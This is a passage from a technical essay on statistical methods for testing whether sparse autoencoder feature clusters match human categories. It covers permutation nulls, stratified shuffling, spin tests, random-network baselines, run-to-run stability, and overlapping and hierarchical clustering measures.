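| CIFAR-20 (photographs) | 20 | 21 | 0.615 | 0.387 |
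| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 9 | 0.815 | 0.544 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 10 | 8 | 0.830 | 0.603 |

AG News and CIFAR-20 have the same NMI, but their ARIs differ by 0.2. The number of categories explains part of this difference. If mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong clusters, an NMI of 0.615 would correspond to an ARI of about 0.68 with four categories and 0.60 with twenty. The rest of the difference must come from the pattern of mistakes.

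A clustering can have nearly the right number of clusters while merging some categories and splitting others. Suppose an algorithm merged four of CIFAR-10's ten categories into one cluster, split two others in half and kept the remaining four intact. It would have nine clusters, an NMI of 0.83, an ARI of 0.51 and an accuracy of 60%. CAESAR's actual scores are close to these, including its accuracy of 57.5%, but the published tables don't show whether it made the same errors. Bacry and colleagues treat NMI as their main measure because it "naturally compares partitions with different numbers of clusters", but in this example NMI would be high even though four categories had been merged.

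### Reporting more than one number

Scoring the clusters at a range of resolutions is the most direct way to tell whether a low score comes from the wrong number of clusters or from a real mismatch. The researcher cuts the same tree at many heights, or runs k-means with many values of $K$, and plots the score against the number of clusters. FINCH's ARI improved from 0.076 to 0.422, which suggests that the lower score was largely due to the level chosen. A curve that stays low everywhere would be better evidence against a match than a single low score. The researcher should publish the whole curve, not just its highest point.

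Homogeneity and completeness show the type of error at a single resolution:

| | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged clustering | 0.59 | 1 |
| Halved clustering | 1 | 0.47 |

Merging categories lowers homogeneity, and splitting them lowers completeness. Splitting a cluster can raise homogeneity but never lower it, so homogeneity should never be reported alone. The same is true of purity, the share of items that belong to the most common category in their cluster. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) treats purity as a fair way to compare clusterings only when they have the same number of clusters. Homogeneity and completeness also give large groups more influence than small ones.

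Scores for individual groups avoid that problem. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting all the $a_j$ and $b_i$ or, if there are too many, either their distribution or how many are above 0.95 and how many are below 0.50. Both sets are necessary because in the merged clustering every category has a perfect $a_j$, since none was split. The failure appears only in the cluster that combines the ten small categories, which has a $b_i$ of −3.81. Just 9% of the pairs in that cluster share a label.

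Averaging these scores without weights is riskier. Warrens and van der Hoef propose a version of the ARI that takes the harmonic mean of two unweighted averages, one of the $a_j$ and one of the $b_i$. They warn that it may have hidden limitations. One is that the harmonic mean doesn't work when one of the numbers is negative. For the merged clustering, the averages are 1 and −1.40, and their harmonic mean is 6.97, although the score should not exceed 1.

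The overlap that Hric and colleagues used for network communities, which compares each category with its best-matching cluster, is easier to interpret:

| Best overlap | Merged | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Large category | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each small category | 0.10 | 1 |

This table describes both clusterings better than any of the single scores. It still needs a chance baseline, because putting all 1,000 features into one cluster would give the large category an overlap of 0.90. Shuffling the labels and recomputing each category's best overlap would provide one. Even then, the overlaps for very small categories would be uncertain, because one misplaced feature separates the only pair in a category of two.

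## Can the items be shuffled as if they were interchangeable?

The permutation model assumes that, if clusters and categories are unrelated, every way of distributing the labels among the items is equally likely. Statisticians call such items exchangeable, because swapping the labels of any two wouldn't change the probability of the data. The assumption is sound when a doctor assigns patients to treatments by drawing lots, but SAE features aren't labeled at random. Two features that respond to nearly the same text will usually get the same label and fall in the same cluster, so they don't provide two separate pieces of evidence for a match.

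### Ten copies of every feature

Suppose a larger SAE replaces each of the twelve features with ten near-copies. Each copy has the same cluster and label as the original, so every count in the contingency table is multiplied by ten. The ARI rises from 0.455 to 0.54 and z from 3.74 to about 48.8. Yet the researcher has no new evidence, because the new table can be calculated from the old one and the number of copies.

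Ordinary shuffling causes the problem because, of the roughly $10^{55}$ ways to assign 40 labels of each kind to 120 features, only 34,650 give all the features in each family the same label. The real labels are therefore compared almost entirely with arrangements that no person would produce, in which near-copies of one feature have different labels.

Block permutation moves whole families instead:

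1. Sort the features into families by how close their directions are, without looking at the clusters or labels.
2. Keep the clusters fixed and shuffle the labels among families, so that all ten copies get the same new label.
3. Recount $w$, repeat many times, and calculate the p-value as before.

This holds fixed the membership of each family, the cluster sizes and, if all families are equally large, the category sizes. For the 120 features it gives a z of exactly 3.74. Each family contains 45 pairs that are always together in both partitions, and each pair of original features becomes 100 pairs of copies. The new count is therefore

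$$w' = 100w + 12 \times 45 = 100w + 540$$

for the real labels and for every shuffle of the families. Subtracting the mean removes the 540, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 100.

| | Observed count | Mean under shuffling | Standard deviation | z | ARI using that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 features | 12 | 5.73 | 1.68 | 3.74 | 0.455 |
| 120 features, shuffled singly | 1,740 | 865 | 17.9 | 48.8 | 0.538 |
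| 120 features, shuffled in families | 1,740 | 1,113 | 168 | 3.74 | 0.455 |

Shuffling single features makes the standard deviation less than a ninth of what it should be, which accounts for most of the inflation. Shuffling families also restores the original p-value of 0.0052.

If real families differ in size, moving labels between them changes the category sizes, so the researcher should recompute the ARI after each shuffle instead of relying on $w$. The families also depend on the researcher's threshold for "close". Ten copies of everything is an exaggeration. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that near-duplicates were rare in SAEs with 8,192 features trained on a small model.

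### Weaker dependence also causes false positives

Shuffling can fail even when the items aren't copies of one another. Geneticists have a similar problem when they test whether a map of some brain property, such as the thickness of the cortex, is related to a category of genes, such as genes involved in learning. They correlate each gene's activity across brain regions with the map, average the correlations within the category, and compare that average with the average for randomly chosen genes. Genes in a category often have more similar activity patterns than randomly chosen genes do, so if one happens to correlate with the map, many others in the category will too.

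Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, tested gene-category enrichment on 10,000 maps of random numbers. When they also scrambled the gene data, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the maps. With real gene data, the average rose to 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, and the worst categories were significant for 23% of the maps in mice and 25% in humans. Smooth random maps, which are more like real brain maps, raised these worst rates to 37% and 36%. A false positive rate above 20% is serious, especially since the tests already corrected for multiple comparisons, though the reported increase of over 500-fold is so large partly because 0.002% is so low.

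The categories with high false positive rates were also the ones published studies reported most often. This is consistent with widespread false positives, but categories such as synaptic transmission could well have real links to many brain properties.

Fulcher and colleagues' remedy is to randomise the brain map instead of the genes, so that the genes in a category stay as similar to one another as they really are. This doesn't fix every test, however. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* found that certain random maps matched every simulated set of genes under some ways of summarising a category's correlations.

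### Spin tests in brain imaging

Brain maps are smooth, so neighbouring points have similar values, and a map with thousands of points contains far fewer independent observations. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that the correlation between two unrelated maps has variance $1/N$ when the $N$ points are independent. Smoothness replaces $N$ with a smaller effective number, so larger correlations arise by chance. Shuffling individual points ignores this dependence, just as shuffling individual features ignored the families.

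Researchers also choose the number of points. *Genetic, cellular, and connectomic characterization of the brain regions* notes that the number of regions in a brain map is essentially arbitrary, which makes the true degrees of freedom impossible to estimate. The number of features in an SAE is also arbitrary, and z tends to grow with it.

The spin test is meant to randomise a brain map without breaking up its smooth patches. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher projects the folded surface of the brain onto a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random amount, and gives each original point the value of the nearest rotated point. Repeating this many times and correlating each rotated map with a second map gives the null distribution. Rotation preserves distances on the sphere, so neighbouring points stay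 neighbours while the patches move to different parts of the brain.

Some spin tests rotate whole regions. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* matched original and rotated regions one to one, so each value appeared exactly once after every rotation. For human categories, one-to-one matching would preserve the category sizes, as the permutation model does. *Time-resolved structure-function coupling in brain networks* used spin tests to compare a brain map with fixed partitions, including seven functional networks and seven classes of tissue.

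In Bazinet and colleagues' simulations, the test had the intended false positive rate of 5% for random maps generated on a sphere, however smooth they were. For maps generated on the folded surface, the rate rose with smoothness, because flattening the folds onto a sphere distorts distances. When Bazinet and colleagues discarded the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most, the rate returned to about 5%. They caution that this threshold may not suit other data, and that the remaining rotations may resemble the original map too closely, which would make real associations harder to detect. Koussis and colleagues cite false positive rates of 2 to 10 times the intended level for earlier spatial methods on very smooth maps. Those rates are still much lower than when smoothness is ignored, but a test designed to account for dependence between items isn't necessarily valid.

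SAE directions already lie on a sphere, so rotating them involves no distortion. But they are spread thinly over a sphere with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's directions and compared them with another's, no pair reached a cosine similarity of 0.7. The nearest rotated feature would therefore have little in common with the feature that received its label, and close neighbours could receive labels from features far apart. A spin test would then break up families much as ordinary shuffling does.

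Koussis and colleagues' own method may be easier to adapt. It breaks a brain map down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength. This preserves the map's smoothness without moving any points. For SAE features, the eigenvectors used in spectral clustering could replace the wave patterns. However, the researcher would have to convert categories into numbers and back, and Koussis and colleagues tested it only on brain maps.

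### Similar directions can produce similar firing

The way an SAE works can produce some agreement between clusters based on direction and clusters based on firing, even when no human concept is involved. An SAE calculates a feature's strength by multiplying the network's activations by the feature's encoder direction, so two features with similar encoder directions get similar strengths on any text. Researchers usually cluster the decoder directions, which are often close to the encoder ones. Lim and colleagues, for example, followed a common practice of starting training with the two identical.

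Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions fired together more than random pairs did, and that the effect was stronger in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b than in layer 0. But SAE training also discourages similar features from firing together, since using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two that do the same job. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, a stable feature and its nearest neighbour hardly ever fired on the same tokens (a median correlation of at most 0.03). Both findings can be true because Li and colleagues counted features as firing together if both fired anywhere in a block of 256 tokens. Neighbouring features may respond to different words in the same kind of document.

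It isn't clear how much of the agreement between direction and firing is mechanical. Li and colleagues' 954 standard deviations can't settle this, because shuffling labels removes the mechanical part along with the rest. A stricter test would rotate the SAE relative to the network:

1. Apply the same random rotation to every encoder and decoder direction, leaving the network's activations as they are.
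2. Adjust each feature's threshold so that it fires as often as before.
3. Run the same documents again and form new clusters from the features that now fire together.
4. Compare these with the direction clusters, which the rotation hasn't changed.

A random rotation of the features changes what they respond to but keeps the documents, the activations, the angles between features and how often each feature fires the same. Any agreement that remains is due to what was held fixed, and the original agreement should be well above it. The test isn't perfect, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random rotation will point many features in directions where they vary little.

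### Starting again from an untrained network

Another option is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built several such networks from the Pythia language models:

| Network | What it has in common with the trained one |
|---|---|
| Saved before training | Architecture and the way it splits text into tokens |
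| Random weights | Also the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Random weights except for embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token |
| Random input vectors | All the trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token occurs |

They trained SAEs on each network, asked a language model to describe 100 features per SAE, and then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired. In Pythia-6.9b, the largest model, descriptions of features from the random-weight networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. Only the network with random input vectors scored near chance. Training made more difference in the smallest models.

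Features from the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, and unlike the trained network's features, they didn't become more abstract in later layers. But single-token features may be enough to produce clusters that match human categories. Even in a network that has learned nothing, a feature for "def" and a feature for "return" would fire in the same documents, because both words are common in computer code. Grouping features that fire together could then produce a code cluster from vocabulary alone.

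To check for this, the researcher trains an SAE on a network with random weights, using the same documents and settings, then clusters and labels its features by the same procedure and calculates the ARI. Repeating this with new random weights gives a range of scores to compare with the trained network's score. The text, tokens, architecture and analysis stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning.

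The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. In brain imaging, *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex* rotated its raw tissue samples and repeated the later processing each time, but could run only ten repetitions. Ten repetitions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. They may still show that the trained network's score is far outside the random range, which is often more useful than a very small p-value from ordinary shuffling.

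Researchers can also randomise part of the SAE and keep the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 on a test of whether single features track known concepts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If clusters from such an SAE match human categories as well as clusters from a fully trained one, the learned directions can't be the reason for the match.

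### Length, frequency and prompt templates

Clusters can also match human categories because both follow a surface property of the text. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of related words in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, the main direction in which the pairs differed was the length of the words' last tokens. Words can also be similar because they share a token, as "armchair" and "wheelchair" may, and tasks can be similar because they share a prompt template.

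Frequency is a less obvious example. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared features that reappeared in almost every training run with features that almost never did. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%. A language model described 38.9% of the unstable features in terms of substrings, such as word endings, but only 11.3% of the stable ones. If the human categories include "word fragments", an algorithm that only separated rare features from common ones could partly match them.

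Stratified shuffling tests whether the clusters match the human categories more closely than a surface property of the items would explain. The researcher groups items with the same template or a similar frequency into strata, then shuffles labels only within each stratum. This preserves the number of items from each category in each stratum, and therefore any match that the surface property alone explains.

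Suppose a study has 40 tasks in two human categories of 20. In the first category, 16 tasks use template A and 4 use template B. In the second, 4 use template A and 16 use template B. A network that clusters the tasks only by template gets an ARI of 0.34, and ordinary shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.0004. If the researcher shuffles category labels only among tasks with the same template, each cluster always keeps 16 labels from one category and 4 from the other. Every shuffle therefore produces the observed score, so the p-value is 1.

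Stratified shuffling loses power as the category and the surface property become harder to separate. In Han and colleagues' study, seven physical tasks and three social ones use templates with two solved examples, so the labels can be assigned within that group in only 120 ways. If all the physical tasks had used one template and all the social tasks another, stratified shuffling couldn't have distinguished the domain from the template, and new prompts would have been needed to do so.

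Controlling for a surface property can also remove part of the concept. Brackets and indentation are surface features, but they are much of what makes code recognisable. Stratifying by punctuation tests whether the network groups code for other reasons, and that may be too strict a test.

Listing every surface property is often impractical, but word or sentence embeddings can summarise many of them at once. The researcher clusters the items by their embeddings, using the same algorithm and number of clusters, and compares the resulting ARI with the network's. For Han and colleagues' tasks, clustering by sentence embeddings gave an ARI of 0.39, and clustering by shared neurons gave 0.78. The researcher can also use the embedding clusters as strata, shuffling the labels within each one to test whether the network matches the human categories better than text similarity alone would predict.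 But embeddings also contain learned knowledge of meaning, so this baseline tests whether the network adds anything to them, not whether its categories are superficial.

Li and colleagues dealt with word length in another way. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate known groups relative to the spread within each group, and discarded the other directions. The clusters became much tighter. But the method uses the groups to choose the directions, so some improvement is guaranteed. The improvement would be better evidence if it also appeared in word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions.

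### Names that come from the same passages

Researchers often ask a language model to name a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. If they also cluster features by which ones fire in the same passages, the names and clusters come from the same data. Two features that fire on the same three legal documents will probably both get law-related names, and the clustering algorithm will also treat them as similar, even if neither has anything to do with law in general.

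Held-out data removes such coincidences. The researcher splits the documents into two halves, clusters the features using the first half, and names the features using passages from the second. The language model that names them must not have access to the clusters. The researcher then calculates the ARI, swaps the halves and repeats. Each document should stay whole in a single half, because passages from the same document resemble each other. If the score is much lower than when the same half is used for both steps, the same-half score was largely due to chance overlap.

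Some studies already use held-out data for related purposes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic interpretability test that checks whether a feature's description predicts its firing on new text. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE that assigns its features to image classes, and these assignments agreed closely with ones estimated from held-out images. Because the SAE was trained with class labels, this agreement shows that the assignments are accurate, but not that the network would group its features by class without them.

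A split can't remove all circularity. If "code feature" means a feature that fires on code, then code features will fire together in new documents too, because both the label and the cluster are based on when features fire. One way to avoid this is to label features by their effect on the model's output, an approach Stępień and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. Another is to cluster features by something other than when they fire.

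Fulcher and colleagues' remedy suggests a suitable null model for labels based on document types. Suppose the researcher labels each feature with the type of document in which it fires most often, relative to how common that type is. The test shuffles the types among whole documents, leaving the clusters and firing patterns unchanged, then relabels every feature by the same rule and recalculates the ARI. Features that fire in the same documents still tend to get the same label, even though the labels are now meaningless. The shuffled scores therefore include the agreement that arises because firing determines both the clusters and the labels, and the real score has to exceed them.

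### A different SAE on every run

All these tests treat the SAE as fixed, but training it again produces a different set of items. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

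The type of SAE makes a large difference. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while the standard type penalises the total strength:

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
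| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features for the main TopK setting to about 8% at 10 billion tokens, where it levelled off. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score well, so measuring stability can reveal a failure that description scores don't show.

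Lim and colleagues found even greater variation in Pythia-70m. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. With 64 active features, 64% were stable, compared with 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. In the last case, 79% of the features fired too rarely to analyse, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, counting features as matched only if both their encoder and decoder directions were close. For one type of SAE, 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the SAEs reconstructed the network's activations nearly as well as the reference did. Features that matched only moderately could have different meanings. In one pair, the feature from the SAE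 trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. A new run can therefore change the human labels as well as the clusters.

This means any single ARI depends partly on chance. Among the twelve features, if a new run put the stray law feature in its proper cluster, the ARI would rise from 0.455 to 0.74. If a second medicine feature joined the first cluster instead, the ARI would fall to 0.28. Such small changes mostly average out over thousands of features, but larger ones, such as splitting different concepts, may not. Neither the p-value nor the standard deviation under shuffling reflects this variation between runs, since both come from one SAE.

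Keeping only the stable features could make the results easier to reproduce but the ordinary permutation test less valid. Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours were more likely to be stable, so a larger share of the remaining features would resemble one another. This selection would also remove many rare features and word fragments, which would change the human categories under study.

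It is safer to repeat the whole analysis, including clustering and labelling, on several independently trained SAEs and report every score. The researcher can also match features between two runs and calculate the ARI between the runs' clusters on those features. An ARI of 0.45 with human categories should be interpreted differently if the runs agree with each other at 0.5 than if they agree at 0.95.

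Coarse clusters may be more reproducible than the features in them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. Their evidence is about shared regions, not partitions, so whether clusters survive retraining remains to be tested.

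## What if concepts overlap or form a hierarchy?

The ARI, z-Rand and the AMI all need exactly one label per item, but many items fit several categories. A feature for "Paris" belongs with cities, with France and with fashion. A feature for corgis belongs with dogs, mammals and animals. Researchers can give each such item a single label, but the score then depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the network.

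### One clustering, three scores

Suppose eight SAE features respond to Paris, Lyon, London, Tokyo, French wine, French verbs, handbags and catwalks. An algorithm puts Paris, Lyon, French wine and French verbs in one cluster, London and Tokyo in another, and handbags and catwalks in a third. This is a sensible clustering, because any two features in the same cluster have a concept in common. Its ARI depends on how a person labels the two French cities:

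| Label for Paris | Label for Lyon | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| France | France | 1 |
| City | City | 0.30 |
| Fashion | City | 0.18 |

Every label in the table is correct, and the clusters are the same in each row. Leaving out Paris and Lyon would give an ARI of 1, but only because it drops the features that are hard to label.

### Counting how many groups a pair shares

Collins and Dent proposed the Omega index in 1988 for covers, which are groupings that let an item belong to several groups. For each pair of items, the index compares the number of groups they share in one cover with the number they share in the other. The covers agree on a pair only if the two numbers are equal. If $t_j$ and $t'_j$ are the numbers of pairs that share exactly $j$ groups in each cover, then

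$$\Omega = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad o = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement}}{M}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_j t_j\, t'_j .$$

Now give the eight features all their labels: four cities, four French features (including Paris and Lyon), and three fashion features (including Paris).

| | Share no label | Share one label | Share two labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different clusters | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
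| Same cluster | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 1 | 28 |

The covers agree on 14 + 7 = 21 of the 28 pairs, so $o$ is 0.75. The chance level $e$ is (20 × 14 + 8 × 13) / 28², or 0.49, which makes Omega 0.51. The chance level again uses the permutation model, except that each shuffle moves a feature's whole set of labels together. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) notes that the index equals the ARI when nothing overlaps. *Community Detection in Multiplex Networks* (2019) notes that it is also valid when only one of the two groupings overlaps.

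Omega doesn't require an arbitrary choice of label. The clustering would also score 0.51 if it had put Paris and Lyon with London and Tokyo, or Paris with fashion and Lyon with the other cities. No partition can score 1 here, because Paris and Lyon share two labels and a partition can put them together in only one cluster. An overlapping clustering that missed only the link between Paris and fashion would score 0.87.

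The Omega index gives no partial credit for near misses. If a pair shares two groups in the reference, it counts as a disagreement whether the clustering puts it together once or never, as *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* points out. *Accuracy Evaluation of Overlapping and Multi-resolution Clustering Algorithms on Large Datasets* (2019) proposes a Soft Omega index that takes near misses into account.

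Omega also can't detect differences that leave the number of groups each pair shares unchanged. Suppose one cover puts the features for Paris, Lyon and French wine in a single group, and another puts them in three overlapping pairs. Any two of these features share exactly one group in both covers, so Omega is 1 if the covers are otherwise identical.

If all pairs share the same number of groups, and that number is the same in both covers, the formula gives 0/0. Pizzorno (2026), in *Quality, Stability, and Selection*, sets the index to 1 in this case. This is reasonable when the covers are identical, but identical covers can also be uninformative. Pizzorno ran community detection methods repeatedly on artificial networks with known groups. When the groups became too weak to detect, one method's runs agreed almost perfectly at some settings while their accuracy fell to zero. They agreed because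 they usually returned the same structureless cover. Agreement between clusterings from different SAE runs could be misleading for the same reason.

Switching to an overlapping clustering algorithm may not help. Pizzorno compared four such algorithms with Leiden, which puts each node in exactly one group. Three were less accurate than Leiden even on networks with overlapping groups.

Another approach matches whole groups. *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge, 2026) pairs each group with the most similar group in the other cover, using the Jaccard index. It averages these values in each direction, weighted by group size, and then averages the two results. The eight features score 0.76, and the individual matches show that the clustering found France exactly (1), fashion partly (0.67) and cities less well (0.50). The measure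 can also compare items that belong to no group, which would be useful for features nobody can identify. However, it doesn't correct for chance.

### Degrees of membership

Sometimes membership is a matter of degree. An SAE feature might fire 60% of the time on code and 40% on mathematics. Rounding this to "code" discards the mathematics, and *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) notes that quite different fuzzy partitions can round to the same ordinary one.

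Fuzzy versions of the Rand index replace "together or apart" with a number between 0 and 1. In a common version, each item has membership shares $u_k$ that add up to 1, and the togetherness of two items is

$$s_U(x,y) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |u_k(x) - u_k(y)| .$$

The fuzzy Rand index is 1 minus the average difference, over all pairs of features, between their togetherness in one grouping and in the other. If Paris is one third city, one third France and one third fashion, and London is wholly city, their togetherness is 1/3. If Lyon is also half city and half France, the index for the eight features is 0.82.

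As with the ordinary Rand index, part of this agreement is due to chance, but chance is harder to define here. Shuffling the items preserves every set of shares, including the number of items with mixed membership. In *Random Models for Fuzzy Clustering Similarity Measures*, DeWolfe and Andrews (2023) find the assumptions of the most common model hard to justify for fuzzy clusterings and propose a framework with three models. JuliaHub's software package *FuzzyClusteringSimilarity* offers four models, and the user must choose one.

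The choice changes the adjusted score even in this small example. Shuffling gives 0.56, while drawing the human memberships at random, with every division into three shares equally likely, gives 0.67.

### Element-centric similarity

Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, compare groupings from the point of view of each item. Their measure uses a random walk. From item $i$, the walk picks one of the item's groups at random and moves to a random member of that group, possibly $i$ itself. With probability $1-\alpha$ it jumps back to its starting item instead. Gates and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. If $W$ contains the probabilities of moving between items and $v_i$ marks the starting item, the long-run share of time spent on each item satisfies

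$$p_i = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \alpha\, p_i W .$$

The similarity of item $i$ in groupings $A$ and $B$ is

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_j \left|p_i^A(j) - p_i^B(j)\right| ,$$

and the overall score is the average over all items. For two partitions, $S_i$ simplifies to the number of items that $i$'s two groups have in common, divided by the size of the larger group.

The eight features score 0.47 against their full labels. French wine scores 0.70 and London only 0.25, so the groupings match more closely for French wine than for London. Gates and colleagues used these individual scores on Facebook friendship networks. Class year matched the communities closely for students in their early years, while major mattered more for older students, a difference that a single score per attribute would not show.

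The main drawback is that a score of 0 doesn't mean chance agreement. Shuffling the features gives an average of 0.39, so 0.47 is only slightly better than chance. Gates and colleagues wanted unrelated groupings with the same group sizes to score above zero, because having the same sizes is a similarity. Researchers testing for a match with human categories would need to report the shuffled average too.

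DeWolfe and colleagues also object that the measure can give a perfect score to two different groupings. For example, one might put every item in a single group, while the other has equally large groups in which every pair of items appears equally often. This is true if the walk can't stay where it is. With the formula given here, comparing three items in a single group with the same three items in overlapping pairs gives 0.98, just short of a perfect score.

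### Comparing whole trees or single levels

Human taxonomies are trees of nested categories, and hierarchical clustering also produces a tree. The simplest way to compare the two is to cut both trees at several levels and calculate the ARI for each pair of cuts. Suppose 16 features divide into animals and vehicles, and then into dogs, birds, cars and boats, with four features each. A network separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but each of its finer clusters mixes two dog features with two bird features, or two car features with two boat features.

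| | Animals and vehicles | Dogs, birds, cars and boats |
|---|---|---|
| Network's tree cut into two | 1 | 0.44 |
| Network's tree cut into four | 0.44 | 0.17 |

In the table, the clusters match the human categories only at the broad level. The 0.17 comes entirely from separating animals from vehicles. Among the animals alone the ARI is −0.17, so the network shows no sign of distinguishing dogs from birds. Levels are harder to match in WordNet because some branches are much deeper than others, so it makes more sense to match cuts by number of groups than by distance from the top.

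Element-centric similarity can compare whole trees. It gives each group a level $l$, from 0 at the top of the tree to 1 at the bottom, and weights membership by $e^{rl}$. Suppose a corgi feature belongs to corgis ($l = 1$), dogs (0.5) and animals (0). With $r = 8$, the value Gates and colleagues use, a random walk from the feature goes through the corgi group 98% of the time. With $r = 0$, it goes through each group equally often. The score for a whole tree therefore depends on how much weight the researcher gives to fine distinctions.

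Comparing whole hierarchies can still be useful. Gates and colleagues used their measure to compare the overlapping, nested communities in brain scans of 48 people, 19 of whom had schizophrenia. A classifier based on these similarities identified the patients with an average accuracy of 84%, better than classifiers based on single levels of the hierarchy. Gates and colleagues cite 75% to 80% for earlier methods, but in a sample of 48 that is a difference of only two to four people.

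### Hierarchies among SAE features

A single SAE can contain both a general feature and more specific ones. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues found such "feature families" in SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts (*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Each family has a parent feature that fires often and several narrower children that fire less often. If the children fall into different clusters, a partition can keep the parent with only some of them.

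Grandien and colleagues tested how well such families form hierarchies in six types of SAE trained on image representations from three models. Most of the SAEs had 6,144 features, with 64 active at a time. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. A feature could have several parents. They then checked, among other things, whether parents were more general than their children, whether the children of one parent were similar, and whether parent and child activations rose together.

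The table gives results for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The last column is the correlation between the similarity of two features' images and the depth of their closest common ancestor in the hierarchy.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 0.19 |
| EWG-SAE (separate groups of features) | 974 | 3 | 0.02 |
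| Matryoshka, nested sets of features | 1,012 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.25 |
| H-SAE (built-in hierarchy) | 6,137 | 0 | 0.08 |

The sixth type, which picks features one after another, produced no hierarchy because its related features rarely fired together. Most of the other types had little hierarchy below the second level. H-SAE has a complete hierarchy by design, but its child features were usually no more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. Imposing a tree on an SAE therefore doesn't ensure that the tree resembles a human taxonomy.

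Some hierarchies were sensible. A bird feature had a chicken feature below it, which had features for roosters, hens and eggs. But the bird group also included angels, and a feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions.

Absorption was a common problem. In its familiar form, a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does, so a "dog" feature might not fire on corgis. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which the general feature fires more weakly as the specific one fires more strongly. Absorption could lower a clustering's match with human categories, because an algorithm that groups features by how often they fire together would find only a weak link between "dog" and "corgi".

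These results give little evidence about agreement with human taxonomies, because Grandien and colleagues measured similarity with image embeddings instead of human judgements. They did check their measures on the ImageNet hierarchy, where parent categories scored as more general than their children in 94% of cases. This is a weak check, because a parent category includes its children's images and is almost certain to be more varied.

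Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features directly with WordNet, a human taxonomy. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. For example, 7 of the 59 bird classes activated one feature in layer 24, so its coverage was 0.119.

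Ninety features in layer 36 responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They matched categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The discussion section says that early layers match the hierarchy better, but the results show the opposite.

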